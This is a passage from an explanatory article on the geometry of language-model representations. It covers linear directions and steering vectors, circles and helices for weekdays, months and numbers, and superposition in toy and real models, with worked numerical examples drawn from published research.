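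The steering result is more convincing than the finding that unrelated concepts are nearly perpendicular, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. Lee and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling by the covariance can bring them even closer to perpendicular. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this kind of geometry occurs practically everywhere, even where it should not. The same objection applies to *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. In that paper, Park and others extended the theory to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and tested it on more than 900 concepts.

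*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of linear representation hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Versions 1 and 2 in the table are the same if any invertible linear transformation is allowed, but not if only rotations are, because a rotation can't change the angle between the number and tense directions.

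### Why training might produce directions

The output step explains part of the pattern. A model's preference for "are" over "is" depends linearly on the final vector, so that preference must have a direction at the last layer. The output step does not explain why "were" and "was" should share that direction, or why researchers find directions in earlier layers.

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, give two reasons why pairs might share a direction. One comes from the probabilities the model has to learn. Suppose that in every context that leaves grammatical number open, the odds of "are" against "is" equal the odds of "were" against "was". Then the two difference vectors, "are" minus "is" and "were" minus "was", must have the same dot product with the final vector of each of those contexts, so they can differ only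 in directions perpendicular to all of those final vectors.

The other reason is the way gradient descent adjusts weights. When the context determines whether the verb is singular or plural, the wrong form should have a probability of zero. The softmax probability approaches zero only as the gap between the two logits grows without limit, so training keeps lengthening the difference vector. In a simplified version of this problem, with the context vectors fixed, gradient descent is known to converge to the direction that separates plural contexts from singular ones by the widest margin. The separation problem is the same for every verb pair, so their difference vectors all end up pointing in the same direction.

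In simulations with three to seven made-up concepts, the difference vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97 in the unembedding. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors scaled to length one, so 1 means they point in the same direction. In LLaMA-2, the average difference between the vectors for French and Spanish contexts aligned better with the matching word pairs than with unrelated concepts, though less closely than in the simulations.

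These proofs cover binary concepts and the last layer. Lee and colleagues note that in experiments, properties tend to be easiest to read and steer in the middle layers, and list this as an open problem. One proposed explanation, which they call largely speculative, is that networks are biased toward information they can retrieve with little computation. This would fit how layers read from the stream, since a neuron needs only one dot product to read a direction.

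Word statistics may contribute too. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) built a mathematical model in which each word has a set of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, that determine how often two words occur together. Embeddings based on these frequencies reproduce the king-and-queen arithmetic that Mikolov and colleagues found. The model also accounts for why the arithmetic still works after the relevant word pairs are removed from the training text, presumably because enough of the pattern remains in the many other words that tend to occur with one gender or the other.

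### Estimating a direction and steering with it

The simplest way to estimate a direction is to average the activations for inputs that have a property, average them for inputs that lack it, and subtract. Suppose one records two numbers from a model's stream for three plural subjects and their singular counterparts:

| Subject | Plural | Singular | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| dogs / dog | (3, 1) | (−1, 2) | (4, −1) |
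| cars / car | (4, 0) | (−2, 1) | (6, −1) |
| people / person | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (−1, 2) |
| Average | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |

A vector that is right on average can be wrong for particular inputs. Adding (3, 0) moves the average singular activation exactly onto the average plural one, and it works reasonably well for "dog" and "car". But it moves the activation for "person" from (3, 0) to (6, 0), further from the (2, 2) that the model uses for "people".

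Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how often this happens in Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model with 32 layers. He used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each dataset, he ran the model on 250 questions, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer. He averaged the differences between the two runs' activations at layer 13 to get a vector, then added it while the model answered 500 new questions.

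Steering raised the logit of the matching answer on average, but for about a third of the questions it lowered that logit relative to the other answer's. This share ranged from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

Steering was more reliable for behaviours where the individual differences pointed in similar directions, as they do for "dogs" and "cars" above, and where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun tried seven ways of constructing the training examples, with and without instructions and worked examples. For the same behaviour, these methods produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no method was consistently better than the others, and they tended to succeed on the same datasets.

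Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple to approximate many behaviours, because the model represents them non-linearly. The results do show that no single shift suits every input, but this could have other causes. A dataset might mix several properties that each have their own direction. Earlier work that Braun cites traced part of the unreliability to the model's preference for particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B". Even a shift along the correct direction passes through later layers that respond non-linearly.

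He also found that linear classifiers could separate the two groups of activations even in datasets where the groups overlapped along the steering vector. This is weak evidence for a better direction, and so against a non-linear explanation, because he fitted the classifiers to 1,000 activations with 4,096 numbers each and checked the separation on the same activations. With more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling, including a random one. We would need activations from new questions to tell whether the better direction is real.

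### Circles for days and months

A single direction suits a property that an input can have more or less of, but it is less suitable for the days of the week. If a model stored the days as the numbers 1 to 7 along a line, the dot product with any fixed vector would be highest at one end of the line, so no single neuron's input could be highest for Wednesday. If the days were on a circle, the dot product with Wednesday's vector would be highest for Wednesday.

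In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search for features that do not split into independent one-dimensional parts. They found such circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that these models use them to work out which day or month comes a given number of steps after another.

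Word statistics may explain the shape. The simplest embedding methods make the dot product of two words' vectors roughly match how much more often the words occur together than chance would predict. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products, and they lie on a circle. They do so because the association depends only on how far apart two seasons are in the yearly cycle.

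Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, proved the general result for word embeddings. If association depends only on distance around a cycle, month number j has the coordinates

a₁cos(2πj/12), a₁sin(2πj/12), a₂cos(4πj/12), a₂sin(4πj/12), …

For statistics like those of real text, the first pair is the largest and forms the circle, while later pairs add smaller waves that repeat two or more times a year. The predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models. The embeddings still formed a circle in the right order when the researchers deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, which provides enough information to reconstruct the circle. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine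 Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, including one among musical chords that produces the circle of fifths.

If word statistics alone can produce a circle, finding one in a model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. It also doesn't show that the points between the days of the week mean anything. Olah had suggested that if a model represented "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence that it had one continuous feature instead of seven related ones. Engels and colleagues reported that the circles did represent time continuously.

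Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little evidence that Llama-3.1-8B represents the time of day as a position between weekdays on the circle. In sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", later hours shifted the weekday's vector towards the next day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. In prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the weekday's vector part of the way towards a neighbouring day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, in the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

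When the researchers moved the vector steadily around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. The stable regions extended outwards from the circle like seven spokes. Sentences that expressed uncertainty between two days moved the vectors mainly along the spokes, and vectors from ordinary web text did not fill the gaps between the spokes. Part of this step-like pattern comes from the names of the days competing as possible next words, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those words. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response, which may be why earlier work that intervened near the output found smooth changes.

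The weekday circle therefore looks like seven of Olah's rays in a shared plane. Both of his linearity conditions could still hold for it. The experiment is evidence against the assumption that every point on a curve drawn through a model's activations represents an intermediate value.

### Numbers on a helix

For numbers, a model has to represent both overall size and details such as the last digit. A helix does both. In its simplest form, it places the number n at

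(n, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

The first coordinate rises steadily while the other two go round a circle once every ten numbers. On this helix, 14 is directly above 4, and 15 is slightly higher than 14 and 36 degrees further round. Lee and colleagues credit Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) with finding spiral representations like this in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, for the numbers in two-digit addition. Later work describes several circles at once, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100.

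Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, tested whether Llama-3.1-8B calculates with these circles, and whether it also does so for months. To answer "What is six months after August?", the model could rotate August's position on the twelve-month circle by six steps, or it could add 6 and 8 to get 14 and then convert 14 to February. Researchers can tell the two methods apart because 2 and 14 are the same point on a twelve-month circle but different points on a circle that repeats every ten numbers.

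The researchers trained a search procedure to find a few dimensions of the activation, then used activation patching on only those dimensions. They took the part of the activation that carried the sum in "6+8=" at layer 18 and inserted it into a question about months. The expected answer was then February, whatever the original question. This worked at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours, and for months it worked about as often as the unaltered model answers correctly. They also did the reverse, inserting the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition prompt. The model then gave the month question's sum, such as 14, in more than 60% of cases, counting errors in which it gave 114 instead. It never named a month. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, as with twenty months after October, it gave the right sum after patching 63% of the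 time.

They also trained probes to read the circles from addition problems and used them to steer the model's answers to the questions about months, weekdays and hours. When they set the angles to those of another sum, the answer changed to the matching month or day. This worked only after they made the circles ten times larger than usual, so the model probably relies on other information as well. A group of 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, wrote the sums for all the tasks.

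The twelve-month circle was present at the word "August" throughout. At the last position, where the model produces its answer, a circle for the answer appeared reliably only around layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the two inputs. Engels and colleagues' interventions could still have worked in such a model, because changing the month on its circle would change the number that later layers read from it. The two teams also studied slightly different versions of Llama. The model may use the circle to represent the starting month and later the answer, but use base-10 features for the arithmetic in between.

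### Curves for counting

Some quantities neither repeat like months nor need a separate last digit. Karkada and colleagues cite *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), in which Gurnee and others studied how a language model decides when to start a new line in text. The model keeps track of its position in the line on a curve and uses the shape of that curve to make the decision. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.)

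The curve lets a single dot product peak at a value in the middle of the range, which a straight line does not. Suppose a model stored a count n as (n, n²). A neuron with input weights (80, −1) would compute 80n − n², which peaks at 1,600 when n = 40 but is only slightly lower, at 1,599, when n is 39 or 41. Extra dimensions in which the curve bends more rapidly can sharpen the peak.

Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts such bends, or "ripples", for sequences that do not wrap around, such as historical years. The leading coordinates change slowly along the sequence, and later ones oscillate faster with smaller amplitudes. Olah had warned against treating the smaller components as noise, because the model may be unable to distinguish neighbouring values without them.

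The same theory explains why linear probes can read years, latitudes and longitudes from language models. A weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and the approximation improves as the probe uses more waves. So a successful linear probe is not evidence that the model stores the quantity along a single direction.

### How common are multidimensional features?

Weekdays and numbers are obvious places to look for circles, so finding them there is weak evidence of how common multidimensional features are. Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a broader search by the interpretability company Goodfire in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*. Their method represents each activation using a few blocks of directions, rather than the few single directions a standard sparse autoencoder uses. In the basic version, it computes the activation's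 coordinates in every block and keeps only the blocks whose coordinate vectors are longest. On artificial data built by adding up known curved shapes, the method recovered the shapes much better than a standard sparse autoencoder did.

The team applied it to DINOv3, a vision model, with blocks of up to 16 dimensions. To measure how many dimensions each block effectively used, they calculated its stable rank, which is the total squared size of its activations divided by the squared size along its strongest direction. If the squared sizes along three directions are 4, 2 and 2, the stable rank is 8/4 = 2. Across 32,000 concepts, most blocks had a stable rank between two and four. One block followed the parts of an arch from its base to its top. In the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, moving step by step through a "pretzel" block produced pretzels with different twists and knots.

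The method also gave a new account of InceptionV1's curve detectors, which are neurons that each respond to one orientation. It found a single block that covered all the orientations continuously. Some of the block's coordinates tracked a curve's orientation through the full 360 degrees, while others peaked twice per turn, at 0 and 180 degrees. The coordinates with two peaks explain why certain curve neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

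The method's design may inflate the number of dimensions. It limits how many blocks an activation can use but does not penalize using more directions within a block, which favors grouping separate one-dimensional features that often occur together. The smooth changes in the generated images are better evidence of truly multidimensional concepts than the stable rank is. Fel and colleagues suggest that two to four dimensions may be natural for vision, since images are projections of a three-dimensional world. Properties of text, such as whether a subject is plural, could well need fewer.

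### Length as a code for position

Circles and curves can satisfy both of Olah's conditions, but a result from recurrent neural networks challenges the second. These networks read a sequence one token at a time and keep a single running vector for all of it. Lee and colleagues report that Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger (2024) found small GRUs, a type of recurrent network, in which the length of a vector encodes a token's position in the sequence. Positions therefore lie at different distances from the centre, like the layers of an onion.

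In a simplified version, let "dog" be (1, 0) and "fence" be (0, 1), and let the network multiply the first token's vector by 10 and the second's by 1. It then stores "dog fence" as (10, 1) and "fence dog" as (1, 10). To recover the order, it reads the largest component first, subtracts it and reads what remains. The vectors still add, but the length of each one encodes its token's position in the sequence, not how strongly the token is present. A probe looking for a "first position" direction would find none, because every position uses the same directions.

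This shows that training does not always produce features whose length measures their strength. The result is only limited evidence about transformers, the type of language model described so far. A recurrent network has to fit the whole sequence into one vector, whereas a transformer has a separate stream for every token, so it has less need to encode order in lengths. Normalisation before each layer also removes a vector's overall size, but it preserves the ratio between 10 and 1, so a transformer could in principle use such a code. In Lee and colleagues' table of evidence for and against linear representations, the GRU is the only example of this type.

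## How one vector holds more properties than it has dimensions

A language model can use far more properties than its residual stream has dimensions. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models store facts about people of very modest fame, presumably more such people than the models have neurons. They explain this by superposition, in which the model represents features as slightly overlapping directions and so stores more features than it has dimensions.

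### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

If features have perpendicular directions, reading one of them with a dot product picks up nothing from the others. However, a space with d dimensions holds only d such directions, because each one uses up a dimension. In the plane, for example, a vector (a, b) that is perpendicular to both (1, 0) and (0, 1) must have a = 0 and b = 0, so there is no third perpendicular direction.

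A d-dimensional space can hold many more than d directions if we accept small overlaps (cosine similarities) between them. Suppose we choose directions at random, setting each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The overlap of two such vectors is the average of d random signs, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 1/64 or about 0.016 when d is 4,096. The chance that the overlap exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(−dε²/2) by the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality that *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) applies to vectors of this kind.

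N vectors form about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs with too large an overlap is at most

(N²/2) × 2exp(−dε²/2) = N²exp(−dε²/2)

This is below 1 as long as N is less than exp(dε²/4), so roughly that many random directions fit with every overlap below ε. With 4,096 dimensions:

| Largest overlap allowed (ε) | dε²/4 | Random directions that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.56 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 10.24 | 28,000 |
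| 0.2 | 40.96 | 6 × 10¹⁷ |

The first row shows that choosing directions at random works poorly when overlaps have to be tiny, since 4,096 perpendicular directions would fit with no overlap at all. But the number of random directions that fit grows exponentially with the dimension and with the square of the allowed overlap. According to *Blessing of dimensionality* (2018), Kainen and Kůrková discovered in 1993 that such exponentially large sets exist. *Approximation with Random Bases* (Gorban, Tyukin and colleagues, 2015) showed that these sets are also typical, so a model wouldn't need to find a special arrangement.

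Carefully arranged directions can overlap less than random ones, but some overlap is unavoidable. Among N directions in d dimensions, with N greater than d, at least one pair must overlap by √((N − d)/(d(N − 1))) or more. This bound approaches 1/√d as N grows, so a large set of directions in 4,096 dimensions can't keep every overlap below about 0.016. At most d(d + 1)/2 directions, or 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions, can have every pair overlap by exactly the bound.

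### What overlap costs

Suppose k features are active at one position, all with strength 1 and with random directions. If a later neuron reads some other feature, it should get 0, but it gets the sum of k overlaps. These have random signs and partly cancel, so the typical size of the sum is √k times that of a single overlap:

noise ≈ √k × 1/√d = √(k/d)

For 100 active features and 4,096 dimensions, this is about 0.16. An active feature reads as 1, plus or minus about 0.16.

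To see whether that is tolerable, suppose the model stores 28,000 features and a later layer treats a feature as present if it reads above 0.5. If we approximate the noise by a bell curve, the errors are as follows:

| Features active at once | Noise | Absent features that read as present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | practically none |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 19 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 4,200 |

How much the stream can usefully store therefore depends on sparsity, meaning that only a small share of the features is active at once. The exponential numbers in the earlier table are misleading because, if every feature is active on a fixed share p of inputs, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues use results from compressed sensing, the mathematical study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to show that the number of recoverable features then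 grows only in proportion to the width. The upper limit on features per dimension is proportional to 1/(p ln(1/p)), so it is about 6.7 times as high for features active on 0.1% of inputs as for features active on 1%.

The square root also relies on the overlaps cancelling. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the noise is k/√d. For 100 active features that is 1.56, which is larger than the signal. A readout that has to work for every possible combination needs a width that grows roughly as k². *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a nearly quadratic requirement for any single linear readout. A method that searches for the smallest set of features that explains the vector needs a width that grows only in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. One layer of a language model can't run such a search, because it only takes dot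 products and applies a simple non-linear function. A researcher with a search algorithm may therefore be able to recover features that the model's next layer can't read reliably.

Overlap also affects steering. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) argues that when features are not perpendicular, an intervention on one inevitably affects others. If "plural" overlaps with an unrelated feature by 0.1, adding "plural" at strength 10 changes that feature's reading by 1, as much as if it had become active.

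### A toy model that learns to pack features

These calculations show that a network could pack features, but not that training would lead it to. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a very small network whose features they chose themselves. Its input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each is 0 with a fixed probability and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter vector, Wx, and the network tries to reconstruct the original from it:

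output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, so the entries of WᵀW are the dot products between those directions. The bias b is a learned constant for each feature, and the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between output and input, weighted by each feature's importance.

With five equally important features, two dimensions, and each feature active 5% of the time, the best solution is a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31, while the others are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. If only the first feature is active, at full strength, and the vectors have length one, then

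WᵀWx = (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31)

The ReLU removes both negative numbers. A bias of −0.31 would remove the two 0.31s, but it would also reduce the correct answer to 0.69. Longer vectors can compensate for this. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, the first output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours are 0.31 × 1.45 − 0.45 = 0. The output is exact only for a feature at full strength. A feature with a strength of 0.5 would come out as about 0.28, so removing interference trades off against preserving weak signals. The trained networks had a slight negative bias and somewhat longer vectors.

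The pentagon fails when certain features are active together. If the first and third are both at full strength, the five features' sums, before any bias is added, are (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5). The largest is for the second feature, which is absent. If each feature is independently active on 5% of inputs, two or more are active on only 2.3% of inputs, while exactly one is active on 20%.

The switch from dropping features to packing them is easiest to calculate for two features in one dimension. The network can store the first feature and ignore the second, or it can store both in opposite directions as x₁ − x₂. If each feature is active with probability p, both are equally important, and there is no bias, ignoring the second gives an average squared error of p/3. Storing both gives the outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which are exactly right unless both features are active, and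 the average squared error is p²/3. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, packing reduces the error from 0.033 to 0.0033. The ReLU is essential because, as Shi and colleagues note, every linear readout of two features in one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

If errors on the second feature count I times as much as errors on the first, where I is at most 1, ignoring the second feature gives a loss of Ip/3 and packing gives a loss of (1 + I)p²/6. Packing is then better when p is below 2I/(1 + I). For example, a feature with a tenth of the importance is worth packing only if each feature is active less than 18% of the time. When p crosses the threshold, the better of the two solutions changes abruptly, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. Their trained networks had similarly sharp boundaries. In a comment published with the paper, Tom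 McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, also without the bias, and found that the best solution changes smoothly in part of the range.

Larger versions followed the same pattern. With 20 features in 5 dimensions, the network stored only the 5 most important when features were always active. As features became rarer, it began to pack the less important ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and eventually it packed all of them. When 400 equally important features shared 30 dimensions, many formed regular shapes, such as pentagons and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regular geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

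Some real features also occur together more often than chance would predict, and others less often. In the toy model, features that tended to occur together got perpendicular directions where possible, while features that excluded each other tended to get opposite ones. "The subject is plural" and "the subject is singular" exclude each other, so a model could save a dimension by storing them as opposite directions along one axis.

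Packing also made the toy networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to cause a large error. Small changes to many other features can add up and distort the reading of one important feature. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They were hesitant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

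### Storing features and computing with them

Retrieving a stored feature is easier than computing a new one. To raise the score of "are" after "The dogs behind the fence", a neuron might compute the logical AND of "the subject is plural" and "a verb is due". A model needs many such combinations, and computing each one uses some of the capacity of its neurons and weights.

Elhage and colleagues showed in a second toy model that training can lead a network to share neurons between computations. The task was to output the absolute value of each feature. Without sharing, each feature needs two neurons, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons could handle 20 features. They gave a 40-neuron network 100 features. When the features were always active, each neuron handled one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons handled several. When each feature was active 0.1% of the time, every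 neuron handled several, and the network still computed a useful approximation of the absolute values.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) gives hand-designed weights for a more demanding task, computing the AND of every pair of m features. The network needs about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, so about 100 neurons would be enough for the 499,500 pairs formed by 1,000 features. The outputs are approximate, and small errors would build up over many layers, so the paper adds "error correction" layers. With these, a deep network of width d can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about d^1.5. For 4,096 neurons per layer, that would be around 262,000, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

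*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that, for a broad class of tasks, computing m features takes at least about √(m log m) neurons and m log m parameters. Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Representing m features, by contrast, can take as few as log m neurons. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles the number of neurons needed to represent them as nearly perpendicular directions, but it multiplies the minimum number needed to compute them by about 1,400.

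Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any task in a large family, such as the ANDs of an arbitrary list of pairs. The weights of such a network have to encode which pairs are on the list. The pairwise AND network can produce about m²/2 outputs from fewer than m neurons because computing the AND of every pair is a single fixed task, with no list to encode. A language model has to learn particular combinations, such as which first names go with which surnames, so the stricter limit is probably the more relevant one. If so, the number of parameters, as well as the width of the stream, restricts how many features a model can compute.

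Superposition also makes a model's weights harder to interpret, because overlapping directions produce the accidental interference weights mentioned earlier. Few of the features involved are active on any single input, so most of these weights have no effect on it, but a list of all of a neuron's connections includes every one. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central obstacle to moving from explaining individual examples to explaining the whole model.

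### Measurements in real models

The main attempt to connect superposition to the performance of real language models concerns scaling laws, the regular way a model's prediction error (its loss) falls as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained versions of the toy model with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. They controlled the amount of packing with a training setting that pushes the length of each vector towards either zero or one.

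With little packing, the network ignored the rarer features, and the loss depended on how common those features were. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss should fall with width m as 1/m^(α−1). With strong packing, the network represented all the features, and most of the loss came from interference between them. The squared overlap of well-spread directions is about 1/m, so the loss should also fall as 1/m. The measured exponents were 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions.

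The researchers then examined four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its unembedding vector as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, though the data were noisy and the researchers did not fit a line to them. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the rest fell as 1/m^0.91 (± 0.04 in the exponent), so doubling the width cuts this part of the loss by 47%. They inferred an exponent of 0.88 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models.

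The exponent is more informative. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, so models that ignored rare tokens should have had an exponent near 0. However, wider models are usually also deeper, and the 1/m prediction covers only representation errors. Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, and they say they don't know what function it follows.

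Overlaps between unembedding vectors are weaker evidence that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. If a model has 50,000 tokens with unembedding vectors of length one in 4,096 dimensions, the average squared overlap between them can't be much below 1/4,096, however training arranges them. Having 50,000 tokens also doesn't mean the model has 50,000 separate features. In version 1 of the earlier table of verbs, four tokens share two dimensions, but they combine only two perpendicular features, number and tense. A real model might also build the unembedding vectors of many tokens from fewer features.

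Measuring superposition in the middle layers requires a list of the model's features, which nobody has. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to extract features from a network and calculates the degree of superposition from an entropy-based measure of how evenly information is spread across those features. The result depends on the autoencoder, and estimating how many features such methods have not yet found is a separate problem.

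### What would count against superposition in the stream

Much of Elhage and colleagues' evidence for superposition in real networks comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers dispute how common such neurons are, but even if they are everywhere, they don't show that the residual stream is in superposition. For example, rotating two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than dimensions.

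The stream can hold properties in superposition even when the MLP neurons do not. Suppose each of the 16,384 neurons in an MLP responded to exactly one property, different for each neuron. They would write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors could not all be perpendicular. Such neurons would therefore be evidence for superposition in the stream. The same applies to mixture-of-experts models, which have many blocks of neurons and use only a few for each token. Elhage and colleagues expect less superposition in the neurons of these models, but the extra neurons still share a single stream.

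The most direct evidence against superposition in the stream would be a set of at most d directions, each with one meaning, that explained the model's later computation as well as a larger dictionary does. Reconstructing every activation would not be enough, since any d independent directions can do that. The larger dictionary's other entries would have to be combinations of these directions, as "several animals" might be the sum of "animal" and "plural". Since entries may be combinations, a dictionary with millions of entries does not by itself show that a model has millions of features.

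Packing would also be of little use if too many features were active at once. If a typical position in a 4,096-dimensional stream had thousands of equally strong and independent active features, the noise would be about as large as the signal.

An experiment could test for packing by adding one feature's vector and measuring how the readings of the others change. If the model has packed unrelated features into nearly random directions, those readings should change by about 1/√d of the added vector's strength, where d is the model's width, so the effect should halve when the width quadruples. If unrelated features never affected each other, their directions would be perpendicular. But overlap alone doesn't show packing, because related concepts may overlap even in a model with dimensions to spare. "Dog" and "cat" may overlap because both are animals, just as neighbouring months overlap on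 their circle. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) distinguishes this structural overlap, which reflects real relationships in the data, from incidental overlap between unrelated concepts. The paper also notes that researchers measure interference almost entirely from the angles between directions. Those angles don't measure how often or how strongly the features are active, and both affect how much a given overlap harms the model's performance.

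## What individual neurons add to the vector

MLP neurons write many of the overlapping directions in the residual stream, and each neuron always writes along the same one. If researchers could say what makes each neuron fire and what its output vector means, they could follow much of a model's computation without first searching for directions. A series of studies in 2026 argues that most interpretability researchers gave up on this approach too early, having thought for several years that single neurons were too muddled to interpret.

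### A detector with a fixed output

If neuron i has activation hᵢ and output vector wᵢ, the MLP adds

m = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + …

Each neuron's output vector is a fixed set of weights, so the input affects only the neuron's activation. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues compared an MLP to a memory of keys and values. In this comparison, a neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is the value stored under that key. In 2022 they reported that the value often raises the scores of a set of related tokens.

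In the three-token vocabulary from the first section, the unembedding vectors were (1, 0.5, 0) for "are", (−1, 0.5, 0) for "is" and (0, −1, 1) for "gate". A neuron with output vector (0.5, 0, 0) and an activation of 4 adds (2, 0, 0), which raises the score of "are" by 2, lowers that of "is" by 2 and leaves that of "gate" unchanged. With an activation of 1, the neuron raises "are" and lowers "is" by only 0.5. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, therefore treat a neuron as a steering vector whose strength depends on the context.

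Most current models use gated neurons, which have two sets of input weights:

h = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the normalised copy of the stream, g holds the gate weights and u holds what are usually called the "up" weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero, so the gate mostly determines whether the neuron is on. The other factor, u·x, can be positive or negative, so the activation can be too. When the activation is negative, the neuron adds a negative multiple of its output vector, which points in the opposite direction.

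Suppose g reads "a verb is due", while u reads a plural subject as positive and a singular one as negative. With the same output vector as before, the neuron does the following:

| Verb due (g · x) | Number (u · x) | Activation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | raises "are", lowers "is" |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | raises "is", lowers "are" |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 | almost none |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 | almost none |

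This neuron handles both forms of the verb, one with each sign of its activation. Researchers call the two signs the neuron's poles. The last row is a "double-negative" activation, where two negative factors give a positive product. Such activations are usually small because SiLU never goes below about −0.28. But the other factor has no such limit, and a value of −20 could give an activation of about 5.6 even though the gate is closed.

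### Why researchers turned away from neurons

There is good reason to expect individual neurons to mean something, even though the coordinates of the stream need not. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations changes what the network computes. For example, a ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The neurons are therefore a special set of axes, and a network can gain by aligning its features with them.

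The examples researchers looked at for a given neuron often seemed unrelated. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, Anthropic, 2023) describes a similar neuron in a small language model, which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A rater scored neurons from that model on a scale from 0 to 14. Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

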